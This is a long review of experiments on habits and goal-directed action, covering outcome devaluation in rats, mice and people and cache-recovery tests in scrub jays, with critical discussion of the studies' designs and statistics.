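A rat that has pressed a lever thousands of times might press out of habit, even if it first pressed to get food. William James similarly attributed it to practice when an absent-minded person went upstairs to dress for dinner and got into bed instead. Psychologists can test for habit in animals with outcome devaluation. They train some animals briefly and others for a long time, make the food unattractive to both groups, and compare how much each group presses in extinction, when pressing produces no food.

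In a 1980 study by Christopher Adams, rats kept pressing a lever for sucrose after he had paired the sucrose with illness. In 1982 he published a comparison of rats given different amounts of training. Every press earned a sucrose pellet, and the rats made either 100 or 500 presses before Adams paired the pellets with lithium chloride. He then tested them in extinction, alongside equally trained rats that had no aversion to the pellets. The aversion reduced pressing in the rats that had made 100 presses but not in those that had made 500. Pressing seemed to have started as a goal-directed action and turned into a habit.

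The schedule on which presses earn food also matters. In 1983 Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams trained some rats on a ratio schedule, where food depends on the number of presses, and others on an interval schedule, where it depends on time. After the rats acquired an aversion to the food, the ratio group pressed less in extinction but the interval group did not. Hu and colleagues note that interval schedules usually produce habits more readily than ratio schedules, even when experimenters match the two for the chance that a press earns food or for the amount of training.

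Mice behave similarly. In *The Effect of Ratio and Interval Training on Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer in Mice*, every press earned a pellet for six days. Over the next 14 days, the requirement for some mice rose in steps to an average of 20 presses per pellet. For the others, the average wait before another pellet became available rose in steps to 60 seconds. In a test after the pellet was devalued, the mice on the ratio schedule pressed less, but the mice on the interval schedule did not.

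### Pressing more and getting more

Dickinson proposed in 1985 that a rat learns what pressing does by noticing that it gets more food when it presses more. A ratio schedule gives it far more chances to notice this than an interval schedule does.

Pérez and Dickinson (2020), in *A theory of actions and habits*, turned this idea into a mathematical model with two systems. One system calculates the correlation between how fast the animal presses and how fast food arrives over a short recent period. The stronger the correlation, the stronger the goal-directed part of the pressing. The other strengthens a habit whenever food closely follows a press, and does so more when the food is less expected. The two strengths add up to the total tendency to press. Devaluing the food should remove only the goal-directed part.

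In an invented example of why practice should matter, a well-trained rat presses steadily, between 18 and 22 times a minute. On a ratio schedule of ten presses per pellet, it earns 1.8 pellets a minute at its slowest and 2.2 at its fastest. On an interval schedule with a one-minute wait, it gets a pellet every 63.3 seconds at the slow rate and every 62.7 seconds at the fast rate, a difference too small to notice.

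A rat new to the same interval schedule can more easily learn that pressing brings food. It presses for a while, wanders off and comes back, and it gets no food while it is away. Some periods therefore contain both pressing and food and others contain neither, so the two are strongly correlated. As the rat settles into steady pressing, the periods with neither disappear, and so does the correlation. Meanwhile, the habit has grown stronger with every pellet.

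The model also predicts that a rat will stay goal-directed if it can choose between two levers that earn different foods. It has to leave one lever to press the other, so however long training lasts, its record will always include periods when it neither presses a given lever nor gets that lever's food.

### Mice trained for two days or seven

Experiments that compare ratio with interval schedules change both the rule and the animal's experience of it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) kept the schedule the same and changed only how long the mice trained on it. They also held each mouse's head still with a steel ring cemented to the skull, so that other researchers could later use the method to follow the same brain cells for weeks. With its body in a tube, the mouse could reach two levers with its forepaws and lick a spout.

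One lever produced a short tone and a drop of diluted Ensure, a nutritional drink, flavoured with chocolate for some mice and vanilla for others. The other lever did nothing.

1. Every press on the working lever earned a drop until the mouse had pressed 50 times in an hour on two days running. This took about five days on average.
2. The mouse spent one day on an interval schedule averaging 15 seconds.
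3. It then moved to an interval schedule averaging 30 seconds, with an hour's session each day. Some mice had two days of this and others had seven.
4. For the devaluation test, the mouse had 45 minutes of free drinking and then ten minutes with the levers in extinction. On one test day it drank the flavour it had worked for. On the other it drank the flavour it had not, which filled it up equally without spoiling the earned one.
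5. After more training came an omission test lasting an hour. A drop arrived every 20 seconds if the mouse left the lever alone, and any press restarted the 20 seconds. The next day the mouse had another ten minutes in extinction.

The 27 mice learned to press at similar speeds. In the test, mice with two days on the final schedule pressed much less after drinking the flavour they had worked for than after drinking the other one (p < 0.0001). Mice with seven days pressed about the same amount after either drink (p = 0.63). The effect of the drink depended on the length of training (F = 29.57, where about 4.2 would have been significant).

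In the omission test, a mouse that never pressed the lever would have collected 180 drops. The mice with seven days of training pressed more than the others (t = 3.48) and got fewer drops (t = 4.40). They still pressed more the next day, when the lever did nothing. By then, one mouse was out of the experiment because its head ring had come loose.

The two tests together are good evidence that the mice trained for two days pressed because pressing produced a drink they wanted. Devaluation alone would not be enough, because there was only one working lever and a mouse might have avoided it as a signal for a drink it was tired of. The omission result is harder to interpret for the mice trained for seven days, because Manusky and colleagues compared the groups' total presses without adjusting for how fast each group had pressed before the test. Five more days of practice might have made the mice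 press faster, and a faster mouse would press more on an omission schedule even if it slowed down by the same proportion. The devaluation result does not have this problem, because it compares each mouse's pressing on one day with its own pressing on the other.

### Switching off the habit

Manusky and colleagues then asked whether these habits depended on the dorsolateral striatum, the upper outer part of a large structure deep in the forebrain. They injected a virus there that made the cells produce an artificial receptor. The receptor does nothing until the animal receives a particular drug, which quiets the cells. Control mice received a virus that lacked the receptor. All 39 mice had trained on the final schedule for either two or seven days, and all received the drug before every test.

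After seven days of training, the control mice again pressed equally after drinking either flavour (p = 0.26). The mice with a quiet dorsolateral striatum pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for (p = 0.01). They also pressed less than the controls in the omission test and got more drops.

This evidence is good but not overwhelming. The treatment mattered more after long training, and the difference was clear for omission (F = 12.16, p = 0.001) but only just significant for the devaluation scores (F = 4.2, p = 0.048). The control mice were also among the 27 in the main comparison, so the same animals partly account for the long-trained mice's failure in both analyses. The drug might have reduced pressing by interfering with a region that helps to control movement. That could explain some of the omission result, where pressing less counted as success, but not the devaluation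 result, because the mice had the drug on both days and pressed more on one of them.

The experimenters used the drug to quiet the striatum only during the tests, after the habit had formed. If mice can then press according to what they want to drink, they must have kept their knowledge of what the lever produces throughout the seven days. Long training had stopped this knowledge from controlling the press but had not erased it.

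Lesion studies in rats had suggested about twenty years earlier that two separate systems control pressing. In 2004 Yin, Knowlton and Balleine damaged the dorsolateral striatum and then trained rats on an interval schedule that gave undamaged rats a habit. The damaged rats still pressed less for a devalued food. Damage to the dorsomedial striatum, next to it on the inner side, has the opposite effect. It impairs learning about what an action produces, and habits appear after fewer sessions, according to *Sustaining temporal attention prevents habit expression during operant learning in rats*. Killcross and Coutureau found a similar split in 2003 between two neighbouring areas at the front of the rat's brain. Damage to one area made briefly trained rats act from habit, and damage to the other kept long-trained rats goal-directed. The opposite effects matter because any damage might make a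 rat worse at a hard task, which would look like habit, but is much less likely to make a rat better at one. Harm to the dorsomedial striatum does not always weaken goal-directed control, however. *Dorsomedial striatal neuroinflammation causes excessive goal-directed action control by disrupting astrocyte function* reports that such control became excessive in rats with inflammation there.

### Rats that stayed goal-directed

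Other laboratories have trained rats for a long time without producing a habit, and some have found that more training made rats more goal-directed. These results are relevant to both the rate-correlation theory and the effect of practice.

Garr, Bushra and colleagues (2019), in *Goal-directed control on interval schedules does not depend on the action-outcome correlation*, trained rats on interval schedules with either a strong or a weak correlation between pressing and food. The correlation did not affect how the rats behaved after devaluation, but the average wait for food did. After moderate training, rats with a 15-second average wait pressed less for a devalued food, and rats with a 45-second wait did not. With more training, the rats with the 45-second wait also came to press less for it. If practice simply turned actions into habits, their sensitivity to devaluation should have fallen.

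Rats on fixed intervals, where the wait is the same every time, also became goal-directed sooner than rats on random intervals. This is hard for the rate-correlation theory to explain because, as *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* points out in connection with an earlier study of mice, fixed and variable intervals have the same overall relation between how fast an animal presses and how much food it gets. The paper's explanation is a computer model in which food strengthens the switch from other activities to pressing, until most of the animal's activities lead to the lever. The paper proposes an experiment to test this model against rate correlation, but nobody had yet run it on animals.

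In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (2021), Garr, Delamater and two colleagues found that rats on fixed and random ratio schedules became, if anything, more sensitive to devaluation with training. They then gave other rats extended training with a pellet for every press, the schedule on which Adams had found habits. These rats remained goal-directed, whether the researchers devalued the food with illness or by letting the rats eat their fill of it. Continued goal-directed control on ratio schedules fits the rate-correlation theory, because pressing faster keeps bringing more food. But the theory was also meant to explain Adams's result, which this experiment did not reproduce.

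Practice can make a movement smooth without making it a habit in the technical sense. Garr and Delamater trained rats on a sequence of actions for 20 or 60 days (*Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity*). After devaluation, the two groups were equally goal-directed on an overall measure of performance.

### Two levers

The rate-correlation theory does best at explaining behaviour when animals have a choice. In 2010 Kosaki and Dickinson gave rats long training on interval schedules averaging 60 seconds. Some rats had two levers available at once, each earning a different food. Others had a single lever that earned one food, and they received the other food without having to press. The rats with a choice still pressed less for a food after it was devalued, but the rats with one lever did not. Both groups had received the same foods in the same chamber, so the foods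 alone cannot explain the difference.

This also helps explain why Colwill and Rescorla's rats stayed goal-directed even after long training, while Adams's rats formed a habit. Colwill and Rescorla used two actions and two foods, whereas Adams used one lever and one food. The designs that best show which food a rat expects may also be the least likely to produce a habit.

Hu and colleagues tested whether the rat has to make the choice itself. Their rats had two levers, presented one at a time in blocks separated by a minute. All the rats trained for 15 days on interval schedules. The experiments varied the average wait and the total food each rat earned.

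| Experiment | Average wait for food | Total portions earned | Pressed less for the devalued food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 seconds | 1,400 | No |
| 1 | 90 seconds | 470 | Yes |
| 2 | 15 seconds | 470 | Yes |
| 2 | 90 seconds | 1,400 | Yes |

Only the rats with a short wait and a great deal of food failed the test. The other groups passed, including the rats that earned 1,400 portions with the long wait, even though single-lever experiments usually need fewer portions to produce a habit. The contrast in the first experiment is weaker than it looks in the table. One group passed and the other failed, but the difference between their responses to devaluation was not significant (F = 3.16, p = 0.09).

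In the third experiment, rats earned the same food pellets on both levers. Over training, they earned 235 on a lever with a 15-second wait and 700 on a lever with a 90-second wait. Half of the 24 rats then acquired an aversion to the pellets. These rats pressed both levers less than the other half did, even though earlier work by Holland had suggested that long training on two levers keeps rats goal-directed only if the levers earn different foods. Hu and colleagues suggest that the different waits helped their rats tell the levers apart.

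Devaluation reduced pressing more on the lever with the short wait than on the other lever, compared with rats that still liked the pellets. Yet the rats with an aversion also kept pressing the short-wait lever more, as a share of their earlier rate. They had all stopped eating the pellets before the test, so they were not pressing because they still wanted them. Hu and colleagues conclude that frequent food strengthens both the goal-directed part of the pressing and the habit. A single lever could not show more of both if an action became more habitual only by becoming less goal-directed. A model that adds two separate strengths, like Pérez and Dickinson's, can allow for this result.

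### What is left of the correlation theory

These experiments do less damage to the idea that two processes add together than to the idea that a correlation between rates controls one of them. The experiments by Garr and colleagues are the most direct evidence against the second idea, because changing the correlation had no effect. Hu and colleagues' experiments raise a different problem for the theory, which explains why choice protects goal-directed control by supposing that a rat's memory holds recent periods on both levers at once. Some of their rats spent about 24 minutes on one lever before they saw the other, so their memory would have to reach back much further than the theory supposes, as Hu and colleagues accept.

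Alternatively, the effect may depend on how close in time the press and the food are. With a short or fixed wait, a press is more likely to come just before food, and the rat may learn sooner what the press produces. Hu and colleagues include this idea in a speculative account in which goal-directed control and habit both grow with training, and both grow faster when food is frequent. A rat on a rich schedule shows goal-directed control early, and habit catches up after many pellets. A rat on a lean schedule may fail a devaluation test at first because it has not yet learned what pressing does, pass after more training, and eventually fail again. This would reconcile several of the findings, since experimenters usually test each rat at a single point in training. But an account with two rising curves can fit many patterns of results, and nobody has traced the full sequence in one experiment.

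Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, proposes that when cues in an animal's surroundings predict food well, the animal stops attending to its behaviour, which becomes a habit. In his view, the habit does not form if the food stays uncertain. Cues do seem to matter in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, where the lever's arrival in the chamber acted as a cue and made rats less sensitive to devaluation. This may be why habits appear in some choice experiments, where lights or tones signal which lever will produce food. Fixed intervals fit the idea less easily. Food that always comes after the same wait is easier to predict than food that comes at random, yet Garr and colleagues' rats were more goal-directed with the fixed wait.

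### When a failed test is not a habit

Most of the evidence for habits has the same weakness, because experimenters infer a habit when devaluation makes no difference, and an experiment can fail to find a difference for many reasons. The rat may not yet have learned the food's new value because it has not tasted the food again. Or it may still eat less of the food but work for it as before, like the rats that Parkes and colleagues tested five hours after they had eaten their fill in a separate cage. The experiment may also have too few animals, or too little pressing in a short test, to detect a real effect. In *Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism*, 20 ordinary mice that had trained for a long time on an interval schedule showed no significant effect of devaluation in a five-minute test. Either a habit or a small effect of devaluation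 could explain that result.

A reacquisition test, or an offer of the food straight after the extinction test, can rule out some of these explanations. In Hu and colleagues' first experiment, both groups pressed less for the devalued food once pressing earned it again. So the rats that had failed to press less in the extinction test did dislike the food, but had not used that dislike to guide their pressing.

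Manusky and colleagues measured how much the mice drank before each test and found no difference between the groups. They also showed with eight other mice that mice can tell the two flavours apart and that a long drink of one makes them prefer the other. Neither check shows that each long-trained mouse wanted its own flavour less by the time it reached the lever. The best reassurance comes from the mice with a quiet dorsolateral striatum, which had the same seven days of training and the same 45 minutes of drinking. In those mice, the drinking did change how they pressed.

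### Habits that turned back into actions

Even a rat whose lever pressing really is a habit may still have the knowledge that would make it goal-directed. Bouton's laboratory has found several ways to bring that knowledge back into use without manipulating the brain directly.

In *Unexpected food outcomes can return a habit to goal-directed action*, Bouton and three colleagues (2020) trained rats for a long time to press a lever for food pellets on an interval schedule. An aversion to the pellets did not reduce the rats' pressing, so it had become a habit by the usual standard. For other rats, the lever earned a different, unexpected kind of pellet in the last training session. These rats did press less after an aversion to the original pellets. Their pressing had evidently become goal-directed again, although its outcome had changed for only one session.

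Eating an unrelated food for half an hour just before the test had the same effect. This could be a problem for devaluation by satiety, which always includes a meal before the test. In rats, the meal itself may interrupt the habit, and the researchers had trouble finding habits when they devalued food this way. Manusky and colleagues used satiety and still found habits in mice. Their mice may differ from rats in this respect, or the drink may not have surprised them because they had already tasted both flavours outside the training sessions.

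A change of place can also make pressing goal-directed again after long training. In *Renewal of goal direction with a context change after habit learning*, Steinfeld and Bouton (2021) gave rats a moderate amount of training in one chamber and then much more in another that looked and smelled different. They paired the pellets with illness in both chambers, so that neither was a safer place to eat them. This did not reduce pressing in the chamber with the long training, but it did in the first chamber. In a further experiment, it also reduced pressing in a third chamber where the rats had never pressed before.

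The result from the third chamber is more informative. A rat might press less in the first chamber because it had learned there to press for the food. It had learned nothing about pressing in the third, so its knowledge of what the lever produced must have carried over from elsewhere, though the habit did not. Bouton concludes that habits depend on their surroundings more than goal-directed actions do. An experimenter who finds a habit has therefore learned how the animal acts in one place after one training history. The animal may well have a record of the outcome that the test did not draw on, as the long-trained mice did.

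### People pressing for snacks and money

The question of whether the devaluation worked is sharpest in experiments on people, because they can say how they feel about the reward. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues adapted the rat procedure for 31 volunteers, who pressed keys for two kinds of snack on an interval schedule and then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. In extinction, volunteers with one day of training pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing. The result has been hard to repeat. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits by long training, two of them with Tricomi's task. Pool, Gera and colleagues, in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression*, then ran the task in four laboratories with more than 300 people, and the length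 of training had no significant effect in any laboratory. Of 306 people, 212 barely changed their pressing after eating the snack. Pool and colleagues suggested that the task produces habits so quickly that one day of training is enough.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of those 212 people still wanted the snack. They replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds that were worth money, and devalued one by announcing that it would now cost the player money. Of the 107 people in the analysis, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. Both groups cut their pressing for the costly picture by a similar amount. Seventy-one people changed their pressing markedly, and most of the other 36 changed it somewhat. Those trained for three days were, if anything, more likely to change markedly (40 of 52, against 31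 of 55), perhaps because they understood the game better.

People whose responses changed least also tended to rate the devalued reward higher. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed data from Pool and colleagues and from a similar experiment by Gera and others, and found the same link between going off the snack and pressing less for it. The correlations were modest, between 0.20 and 0.32, so weak devaluation explains only part of the difference between people. But they show that a group's average can hide individuals who still wanted the food. Pool and colleagues had checked the average, which fell in every laboratory. Before saying that a particular rat or mouse has a habit, experimenters need to know whether that animal would still eat the food, and they can find out by offering it some after the test.

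## Scrub jays searching for food they had hidden

Omission schedules changed the consequence of a pigeon's or chick's approach but not its appetite, so they could not show, as a devaluation test can, whether a bird takes the current value of food into account. *Memory for the content of caches by scrub jays (Aphelocoma coerulescens)* (Clayton and Dickinson, 1999) reports a devaluation test on scrub jays, North American birds of the crow family that hide food in stores called caches and return for it later. The experimenters let the jays hide two foods, fed them one of the two shortly before they went back, and recorded where they searched.

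### Ice-cube trays and toy bricks

Rats have to learn to press a lever before an experimenter can test why they do so, but jays hide and recover food without any training. Clayton and colleagues describe a method that uses this behaviour. The jays hide food in the holes of an ice-cube tray filled with sand or bits of corn. Lego Duplo bricks surround the tray in an arrangement that the experimenters use only once, so a jay can tell the tray from others and has never searched it before. A clear plastic strip can close off one row of holes.

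Each jay is tested alone in its home cage. It hides food in trays in the morning, and the experimenters then remove the trays, record which food is in which hole, and clear out any food hidden elsewhere in the cage. They return the trays that afternoon or some days later for the jay to search. They take away its ordinary food, a powder it cannot hide, before both hiding and searching so that it is hungry each time.

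The experimenters filmed one jay that killed or stunned its waxworms (moth larvae) before burying them, covered them with material from the next hole, and then looked at the bricks for a few moments, as if memorising the spot. The digger wasps also looked as if they were planning, so the experimenters needed a test.

### Peanuts in one tray, dog kibble in the other

In Clayton and Dickinson's first experiment, each jay hid peanuts in one tray and pieces of dog kibble in another, in separate sessions. It got both trays back either 4 hours or 172 hours (just over a week) later. Just before that, the experimenters let it eat one of the two foods in powdered form. After eating a powdered food, jays eat and hide less of that food, so the powder lowers the food's incentive value. Before the critical tests, the experimenters also secretly emptied the trays.

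After eating one of the two foods, the jays searched more in the tray where they had hidden the other. Clayton and colleagues present the experiment as a version of Adams and Dickinson's rat experiment. Because each jay chose between two foods, the experiment is even closer to Colwill and Rescorla's design with two actions.

| Step | Rats | Jays |
|---|---|---|
| Learning what goes with what | Press a lever for pellets and pull a chain for sucrose, over many sessions | Hide peanuts in one tray and kibble in another, once each |
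| Devaluation | Eat one food to satiety, with no lever or chain available | Eat one food as powder, with no trays available |
| Test | Lever and chain are back, but neither produces food | Both trays are back, but neither contains food |
| Sign that the animal expects the food | Does more of the action that earned the other food | Searches more in the tray where it hid the other food |

The rats had pressed the lever hundreds of times and got food for it, but the jays had never found food in either tray, because both trays were new and the jays had put the food there themselves. Searching these trays had not yet been rewarded, so the law of effect could not have strengthened it. A jay might have a general habit of searching trays from earlier experiments, but that habit would lead it to search both trays equally. A habit learned through reward is therefore a less plausible explanation for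 the jays' behaviour than for the rats'.

The powder also avoids the problem Dickinson and Balleine found with thirst and illness, because a jay tastes the food as its appetite for it fades.

A jay could still pass this test without expecting its search to produce anything. A tray in which it has hidden peanuts might come to remind it of peanuts. If the jay is full of peanuts, the reminder loses its appeal, and the jay goes to the other tray. The monkeys that chose between objects could have passed their test in the same way.

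### Toddlers and an empty box

A study of children shows how such an association could mislead an experimenter. Russell and Thompson (2003), in *Memory development in the second year*, based their procedure on research with scrub jays, and Clayton and colleagues later used the results to explain why the jay experiments had needed a control. By their account, a child watched an adult put two attractive toys into two boxes, then saw another adult come in and take the toy out of one box. The child then picked a box. Children under 20 months mostly picked the empty one, and children did not consistently pick the box that still had a toy in it until they were about two years old.

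Clayton and colleagues suggest that the children may have preferred the empty box because each sighting of a toy at a box made that box more attractive. The children had seen a toy at the empty box twice, once going in and once coming out, and at the other box only once. A child or a jay that chose this way would still appear to choose sensibly in a test where nothing had been removed.

In Russell and Thompson's study, children aged 21 to 25 months generally succeeded, and they did about as well on another task that they could solve only by remembering where the objects were. Russell and Thompson argue that, on the simplest interpretation, the children solved both tasks by knowing where the objects were, without recalling the moment when someone took one away. A jay could likewise keep track of what is in a tray without remembering the morning when it hid the food.

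### Six pairings against three

Clayton and Dickinson had already run the control with jays, in their second experiment.

1. In the morning, a jay hid three peanuts in one side of tray A and three in one side of tray B.
2. It then hid three pieces of kibble in the other side of each tray.
3. Three hours later, it recovered the three peanuts from tray A and the three pieces of kibble from tray B.
4. The experimenters took the trays away, removed the remaining food, and fed the jay one of the foods as powder.
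5. The jay got both trays back and could search wherever it liked.

An experimenter can now count how often each tray has been paired with each food, treating each item hidden and each item recovered as one pairing.

| | Tray A | Tray B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairings with peanuts | 3 hidden + 3 recovered = 6 | 3 hidden = 3 |
| Pairings with kibble | 3 hidden = 3 | 3 hidden + 3 recovered = 6 |
| What the jay had left there | 3 pieces of kibble | 3 peanuts |

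After a jay eats powdered kibble, its associations with kibble should no longer attract it, which leaves 6 pairings with peanuts for tray A and 3 for tray B. If the jay relies on these pairings, it should search tray A, like the toddlers who went to the empty box. If it remembers what is still in each tray, it should search tray B, because tray A contains only kibble. Other jays ate powdered peanuts, which reverses both predictions.

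The jays searched more in the tray that still had the food they wanted. Within each tray, they also searched more on the side where food should have remained than on the side they had emptied, and this preference was much larger in the tray with the wanted food. The simple account still fails if pairings are counted separately for each side. The peanut side of tray A still has 6 pairings and the peanut side of tray B still has 3, so the account predicts that the jay will search most in a place it had emptied itself.

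Nor does the result depend on treating all pairings as equal. Let each peanut hidden add *h* to a tray's attraction and each peanut recovered add *r*. For a jay full of kibble, the two trays then compare as follows:

tray A − tray B = (3*h* + 3*r*) − 3*h* = 3*r*

The jay should prefer tray A whenever *r* is above zero. An association can produce the observed result only if *r* is negative, meaning that recovering a peanut makes the place less attractive.

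### Links that searching weakens

*r* could plausibly be negative. After taking the third peanut, a jay may keep poking and find nothing, which on Rescorla and Wagner's theory would weaken the link between the place and peanuts. The arithmetic above counts only the jay's successful searches.

Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023) built a computer model on a rule of this kind in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*. In their model, hiding an item adds one to a count that links the place with that food, and each inspection of the place subtracts one. While the count is above zero, the simulated bird remembers that food when it sees the place. It is most likely to search where it remembers a food it is hungry for. In the experiment with trays A and B, the count for peanuts would be 3 − 3 = 0 in tray A and 3 in tray B. A simulated bird full of kibble should therefore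 prefer tray B, as the real jays did.

The model reproduced the main findings of 28 published experiments on food-hiding birds without simulating any future event. When Brea and colleagues removed its links between places and foods, it did much worse on the experiments about memory. The model therefore does not explain the jays' behaviour as habit in Thorndike's sense. A simulated bird stores which food is where and combines that with its present appetite. It would therefore pass a devaluation test even though it has no information about the outcome of searching.

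Brea and colleagues also tried a model that plans by replaying past events, but it fitted the data no better. The comparison does not help explain how the jays search for hidden food, because both models use the same search rule and differ only in how they represent the choice of what to hide.

The children's study suggests a way to test whether jays use the rule or something more flexible. The toddlers watched somebody else empty the box. Similarly, an experimenter could take the peanuts out of tray A while the jay watched from behind a screen. In the model, only the bird's own inspections lower the count, so a simulated bird would still be drawn to tray A for peanuts, whereas a jay that updates its knowledge from what it sees would not.

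### Crickets that went off early

Hidden food can lose value because the animal is full or because the food has spoiled. Brea and colleagues describe an experiment on spoiled food that Clayton, Yu and Dickinson published in 2003. On each of three days, jays hid peanuts in one half of a new tray and crickets in the other half. In earlier trials, crickets had still been fresh after three days. The jays got each of the first two trays back three days after filling it, and some of them found good peanuts but rotten crickets. When these jays then got the last tray back, they searched it less for crickets than for peanuts.

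These jays had hidden the last batch of crickets before they learned that crickets were decaying early, and they had never found a decayed one in that tray. *Why might animals remember?* treats this as evidence that jays update their predictions about whether hidden food has decayed. But the jays learned about the early decay by searching. They had twice looked for crickets of a certain age and found them decayed, and by the law of effect that alone could make them less likely to look again, with the memory of the crickets acting as a cue. Brea and colleagues' model reproduces the finding in much this way, by lowering the weight it gives to crickets hidden three days ago. The powdered food is the better test of goal-directed action because the jays ate it away from the trays.

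### Choosing one tray or avoiding the other

Jays in these experiments rarely stop searching, so if there are only two trays and a jay avoids one, it will end up at the other, whatever it expects to find there. Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025), in *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, raise this problem about an earlier kind of experiment, in which jays choose between waxworms that rot and nuts that keep. The problem also applies to Clayton and Dickinson's first experiment, where a jay full of peanuts might have gone to the kibble tray only to avoid the peanut tray.

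Worsfold and colleagues added two control trays, which stayed covered until the test. Each jay hid waxworms in one open tray and pine nuts in another, then searched all four trays 4 or 76 hours later. The experimenters removed all the food before each test. In training, the worms had been fresh after the short delay but decayed and black after the long one.

Only 4 of the 11 jays finished. The others would not hide both foods, stopped hiding food during training, or otherwise did not take part. The four searched the trays where they had hidden food more than the control trays (p = 0.068, the lowest value possible in this test with four birds). They searched the worm tray most after the short delay and the nut tray most after the long one, but this change was not significant for searches overall (F = 1.80, p = 0.27). After the short delay, all four jays went to the worm tray first. After the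 long delay, one went first to the nuts, one to the worms and two to control trays.

Worsfold and colleagues separated targeted pokes, in which the bird put its beak straight into a hole, from swipes, in which it dragged an open beak across the surface. The change was significant for pokes, which the birds aimed at the worm tray especially after the short delay (F = 40.4, p = 0.008). Pokes may well be the better sign that a jay is looking for a particular item, but this result came from one of many comparisons on four birds.

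Clayton and Dickinson's experiment with trays A and B is less open to this problem, because the sides that the jay had emptied served as controls. A jay that was full of kibble and merely avoided places linked with kibble could have gone to the peanut side of either tray. The jays favoured the peanut side that still held peanuts.

The small scale of this research is a bigger worry. The jays in the experiment with trays A and B made an average of about six searches or fewer on each side of a tray. The 28 experiments that Brea and colleagues modelled used between 4 and 24 birds, and some birds took part in several of them, so positive results from the same colony are less independent than they appear. When Brea and colleagues simulated the experiments with the same numbers of birds, only 48 to 55 per cent of the runs gave the same pattern of significant and non-significant results as the real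 birds. With ten times as many simulated birds, 85 to 90 per cent did. So even if real jays behaved exactly like the model, about half of all faithful repetitions would give a different pattern of results.

### Going to a place

Clayton and colleagues conclude that the jays anticipated the immediate consequences of searching, and that basic Pavlovian processes cannot easily explain this. Their evidence is strong against an attraction that grows each time a place and a food are paired, but weaker against an attraction to any place where the bird remembers food it wants.

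The second kind of attraction could produce everything the jays did. A jay searches a tray by going to it and putting its beak in, and hungry birds may approach food whether or not approaching gets them any, as Hershberger's chicks did. A jay might know that there are peanuts in tray B, want peanuts, and be drawn there without using any knowledge that digging produces them. Its searching would then meet the desire criterion for goal-directed action, but the belief criterion would remain untested, because neither of Clayton and Dickinson's experiments changed the consequences of searching.

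An omission schedule would reverse the usual relation between approaching the tray and getting food. A motor could close a lid over the tray whenever the jay came near and open it after the jay had kept away for 20 seconds. A jay that searched in order to get food should learn to wait, while one that was only drawn to the place should keep approaching and so keep the lid closed. Success would be more informative than failure because, as the pigeon experiments showed, a bird that failed might still know what its approach did.

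Researchers could adapt the test in which rats pushed one pole in two directions. A jay could learn to slide a cover left for peanuts and right for kibble, eat its fill of one food, and then choose which way to slide the cover when the hole is empty. Because the hole stays in the same place, an attraction to places could not easily explain a preference for one direction. But the jay would have to learn the task through repeated reward, as rats do, so the test would lose the most unusual feature of the original experiment, in which the birds had never found food in the trays they searched.

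In any such test, it matters whether the jays are fed before or after the food is hidden. In the pilfering experiment in *Current desires of conspecific observers affect cache-protection strategies*, jays ate one food for 15 minutes and then watched an experimenter hide eight pieces of each of two foods. Having the experimenter hide the food fixes how much of each is in the tray, which is useful when jays have strong preferences. But a jay that is already full of one food may pay less attention to where that food goes, and so search for the other because it remembers better where it is. Clayton and Dickinson fed their jays powdered food after the hiding, so the powder could not have affected what they had noticed. A stricter test should keep that order, add trays that the jay has never used, and offer both whole foods afterwards to check that each bird still wanted one less than the other.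 It would also need many more birds willing to hide food in trays, which may be the hardest part.

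## Jays deciding what to hide for later

A jay that searches a tray finds out within seconds whether it holds food, but a jay that hides a peanut gets nothing for it until it comes back, which may be much later. Clayton and colleagues note that Clark's nutcracker, another bird of the crow family, may hide food in October and recover it up to nine months afterwards. Hiding food is not enough to show that a jay plans, since a wasp stocking her nest also looks as if she is planning. Part of the behaviour is clearly innate, because scrub jays that have no suitable food hide stones, which are of no use to them. Even so, what a jay hides, and where, might depend on what it expects to get back.

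### A need the bird does not yet feel

In 1997 Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis argued that only humans can act for a need they do not yet have. They drew on the work of Wolfgang Köhler, Norbert Bischof and Doris Bischof-Köhler, and called the idea the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. They held that other animals are "bound to a present that is defined by their current motivational state". A rat pressing a lever for pellets it wants now is consistent with the hypothesis, but a bird that stored peanuts while it had no appetite for them, because it expected to want them tomorrow, would refute it.

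A jay's current appetite affects how much it hides. In *Motivational control of caching behaviour in the scrub jay, Aphelocoma coerulescens*, Clayton and Dickinson (1999) found that jays hid fewer items if they had just eaten or hidden others, especially items of the same kind. After eating one powdered food, they hid less of that food in particular. Clayton and Dickinson concluded that both the system that controls feeding and a separate urge to hide influence hiding.

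So a jay tends to hide the food it wants to eat at that moment, as the hypothesis predicts. This also makes the hypothesis testable, because an experimenter can use powdered food to give a jay one appetite when it hides food and a different one when it comes back.

### Worms that vanished or went bad

Before testing for foresight, Clayton and three colleagues asked whether the outcome of hiding food affects jays' hiding at all. In an experiment published in 2005, jays could hide as many waxworms and peanuts as they liked in a tray. They got the tray back the same afternoon on half of the trials and four days later on the others. The peanuts were always intact, but different groups of jays found different things in place of their worms.

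| What the experimenters did with the hidden worms | What the jays hid over eight trials |
|---|---|
| Replaced them with fresh ones | More worms than peanuts on every trial but the last |
| Took them away | Fewer and fewer worms and more peanuts, until they had almost stopped hiding worms |
| Replaced them with worms soaked in detergent and bitter quinine | Fewer worms than peanuts after two trials, and almost no worms by the fourth |

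The jays spat out the soaked worms. They learned to stop hiding worms faster when they found them spoiled than when they found them missing, perhaps because a jay that finds nothing may have forgotten where it put the food. When the experimenters later offered fresh worms and peanuts to eat, the jays that had found spoiled worms still chose worms almost every time. They had stopped hiding worms but wanted them as much as before, so the experiment had changed the result of hiding a worm rather than the value of a worm.

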